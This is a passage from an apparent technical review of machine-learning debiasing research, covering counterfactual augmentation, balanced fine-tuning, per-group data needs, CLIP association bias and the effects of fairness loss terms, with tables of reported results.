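Better counterfactuals recovered most of the language ability lost with ordinary CDA, but removed only about one more point of bias. Unnatural text therefore seems to explain much of the damage from balanced fine-tuning but little of the remaining bias.

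Parihar and colleagues measured bias after every pass through the data and found that the scores levelled off after about 75 to 85 passes, with both models in the table still above 50%. Less damage would allow longer training, which should help equal weights catch up, but this result is evidence that a short training run did not cause the remaining bias. The scores may have levelled off because the training text came from news commentary, which may not cover the stereotypes in StereoSet.

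Some counterfactuals are grammatical but should not be treated as equivalent to the original. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a hateful post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the hate speech, but replacing it with "women" does not. A classifier that has to give all three versions the same score learns to ignore a difference that affects whether the post is hate speech.

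Their method swaps in other names from a list of 77 social groups and uses GPT-2 to estimate how likely each version of the sentence is. It penalises the classifier for scoring two versions differently only if the new one is at least as likely as the original. On posts from the social network Gab, this gave an F1 score of 73.3, the same as ordinary training. Garg and colleagues' approach, which applies the penalty to every counterfactual version of the non-hateful posts, gave 70.0. On neutral test sentences, where the group should make no difference, the new method cut the average difference between versions from 1.99 to 0.87, while the older approach left it at 1.98.

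The likelihood test is only a rough guide to whether two versions are equivalent. When annotators, who were also the paper's authors, chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, their choices matched GPT-2's 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test also works poorly for removing stereotypes about occupations. If a biased model assigns a lower likelihood to "he is a nurse" than to "she is a nurse", the filter rejects the swap from "she" to "he", even though that swap would counter the stereotype.

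Weighting examples by bias would not fix any of these problems, and it could make them worse if most of the faulty examples are counter-stereotypical, like the failed pictures of male midwives.

### Gains that come from fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning on almost any text changes a model, and some of those changes can look like debiasing. Görge and colleagues tested this by including a control that many studies omit, a model fine-tuned on the original text without debiasing. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for the largest model:

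| Measure | Pretrained | Original text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (ideal 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ (ideal 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Male share of gendered words, stereotypically male jobs | 79% | 80% | 36% | 53% |
| Female share of gendered words, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |

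On the first three measures, the model did better after fine-tuning on the debiased text than before, but it did better still after fine-tuning on the original text. Fine-tuning on the original text also lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 60.0% to 53.6%, so some of the apparent fairness may be a side effect of the model becoming less capable. Results for the smaller models were mixed. For example, Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better on CrowS-Pairs with debiased text than with the original, but worse on RedditBias.

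The last two rows come from a simpler test, in which the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". The debiased text had a clear effect on this test, while the original text did not. With checked swaps, the model's answers for stereotypically male jobs were split almost evenly between men and women. But both debiased versions made the model more biased for stereotypically female jobs.

This happened because the researchers balanced the total number of male and female words rather than the number for each job. Male words outnumbered female ones by about 2.5 to 1, so the program changed men to women but never women to men. The model then produced more women for every kind of job, including nursing. The totals were not fully balanced either. The female share was still 8 or 12 percentage points from half, depending on the type of swap.

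The experiment is therefore a weak test of fine-tuning on data balanced within each role, but it gives a good reason to measure bias separately for each role. A developer who did that would have found too few male nurses and too few female engineers, and could have corrected both. Görge and colleagues similarly recommend changing the data to target the biases a model already has.

General effects of fine-tuning cannot easily explain why CSD beat equal weights in the direct test, because both methods used the same images, but they could explain part of the improvement from the original model to the equal-weight one. Fine-tuning another copy on unbalanced images would show how large that part is.

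### Some groups are harder to learn

Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal accuracy. For *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained models to decide whether two photos show the same person. They compared training sets with 89 different racial mixes, each containing 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, and measured how much accuracy varied across African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces.

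With 25% of the people from each group, average accuracy was 75%. Raising the African share to 30% and lowering the others to 23.3% each kept the average the same and made accuracy more even across groups. Accuracy was most even with 25% African faces, 75% Asian faces and none from the other two groups.

The smallest variation among 89 mixes will partly reflect luck, so the exact mix that produced it means little. The photos also differed between groups. Asian and Indian faces took up more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, which may have made those photos less useful. Gwilliam and colleagues argue that face size can't be the whole explanation, because an even split between African and Caucasian faces would then have been best, and it was not.

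If some groups are harder to learn than others, the right number of examples for each group depends on how quickly the model improves on it. Suppose each group's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples, and one group's error rate is 1.2 times the other's when both have the same number. To equalise the error rates, the harder group would need 1.2² = 1.44 times as many examples as the other, or 59% of the data.

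This explanation supports unequal weights, but not necessarily weights based on Skew, which doesn't measure accuracy. Weights based on each group's error would be more suitable. Even those could miss the benefit that training on one group can have for others. In the face-recognition study, training on African faces alone produced less bias than training on a balanced set. A score based only on the model's bias or error for each group cannot predict this.

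### Associations change slowly

A model can be biased about how common a group is or about what the group is associated with. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) calls these representation bias and association bias. For example, a model with representation bias favours the label "man" over "woman" for pictures that show neither, while a model with association bias connects "pilot" with men.

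Researchers trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, each on a billion pairs of images and text. To see how quickly the models could unlearn bias, they switched between the original data and a balanced version partway through training. Representation bias depended mainly on which data came last, and using balanced data for the final 10% of training was enough to reduce it substantially. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came at the beginning or the end.

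Ten per cent of this training is 100 million pairs, about 2,000 times the number of training images in CMSC, the dataset used to test CSD. The comparison is rough, because CMSC targets particular stereotypes and fine-tuning updates a model that is already trained. Still, it suggests that brief fine-tuning on balanced data could correct a general preference for one group long before it corrects the model's associations.

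If associations fade in proportion to how much balanced data the model sees, giving more weight to the examples that counter them should make better use of a short training run than weighting all examples equally. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test this because they aimed to balance the data rather than focus on the model's strongest biases.

In one version of the data, the researchers removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In another, they also removed correlations between gender and related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", in case the model learned the stereotype through them. The extra changes reduced representation bias but made association bias worse. The researchers think this happened because no selection of the data could satisfy all the requirements at once. Weighting examples to correct for gender, race and age together may run into the same problem.

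### A loss with no fairness term

Ordinary training rewards a model only for correct answers. A fairness term adds a penalty for differences between groups. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning models already trained to classify skin lesions or chest X-rays: on balanced data, on unbalanced data with a fairness term, and on balanced data with a fairness term.

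The next table shows equalised odds, which here measures how much the error rates differ between two groups. Lower values are better. All the models use the ResNet-50 design, and the test images come from different collections than the training images.

| Attribute and test set | Before | Balanced data | Fairness term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.123 |
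| Skin tone, DDI | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Age, CheXpert | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Age, NIH | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| Gender, Atlas | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Gender, PAD | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

Balanced fine-tuning reduced the difference in error rates in six of the 16 combinations of model, attribute and test set, increased it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Many of these changes are smaller than the variation between runs, which suggests that balanced fine-tuning had no reliable effect.

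Yan and colleagues write that methods with a fairness term consistently did better, but their results vary by attribute. For skin tone and age, adding the term to balanced data helped in seven of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. For gender, it helped in one, hurt in five and made no difference in two. The original models were less biased by gender than by skin tone or age, so the fairness term seems to have helped with large biases and often made small ones worse.

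The reason may be that this fairness term is itself a kind of loss weighting. For images with a positive label, the term is the difference between the two groups' average losses. Let L₁ be the loss of the group for which the model does worse and L₂ the loss of the other group. If the groups are the same size and β sets the balance between accuracy and fairness, training minimises:

β(L₁ + L₂)/2 + (1 − β)(L₁ − L₂) = (1 − β/2)L₁ + (3β/2 − 1)L₂

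With β = 0.8, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so the worse-off group counts three times as much. With β = 0.5, they are 0.75 and −0.25, so the model is trained to do worse on the better-off group. The weights depend only on which group is behind, so a small gap gets as strong a correction as a large one. This could push the model past equality and make a small bias larger. CSD's weights shrink as the bias does, which should make such overcorrection less likely.

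Adding this kind of fairness term means weighting the groups unequally according to how the model treats them, much as Cheng and colleagues recommend. Its absence is therefore hardly a separate explanation for why balanced fine-tuning falls short. Other fairness terms, such as logit pairing, work differently.

The full SWiFT method also estimates how much each parameter contributes to bias and to accuracy, and makes the largest changes to those that contribute mainly to bias. It reduced equalised odds for skin tone to 0.096 on Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.064 on DDI. Because SWiFT combines these weighted updates with balanced data, a fairness term and a partial reset of the last layer, comparing it with balanced fine-tuning doesn't show how much the fairness term alone helps.

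A fairness term can also make a model equally bad for both genders. When Schrouff and colleagues added one to training on the unbalanced CelebA data, the equalised odds gap fell from 0.243 to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 31% to 15%. The model must have done almost as badly on people of the other gender with the same hair colour, because the error rates were so similar.

They also found that balanced data and fairness terms can interfere with each other. When they trained a model on the original data to predict whether readers would find a product review helpful, a fairness term made it more robust. At medium strength, the same term made the model less robust when they trained it on balanced data, because balancing had created a new link between the attribute and the useful parts of the text. But adding a fairness term to balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy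 on the digits whose colour depended on both the attribute and the label. A developer combining the two methods should therefore test each alone and both together.
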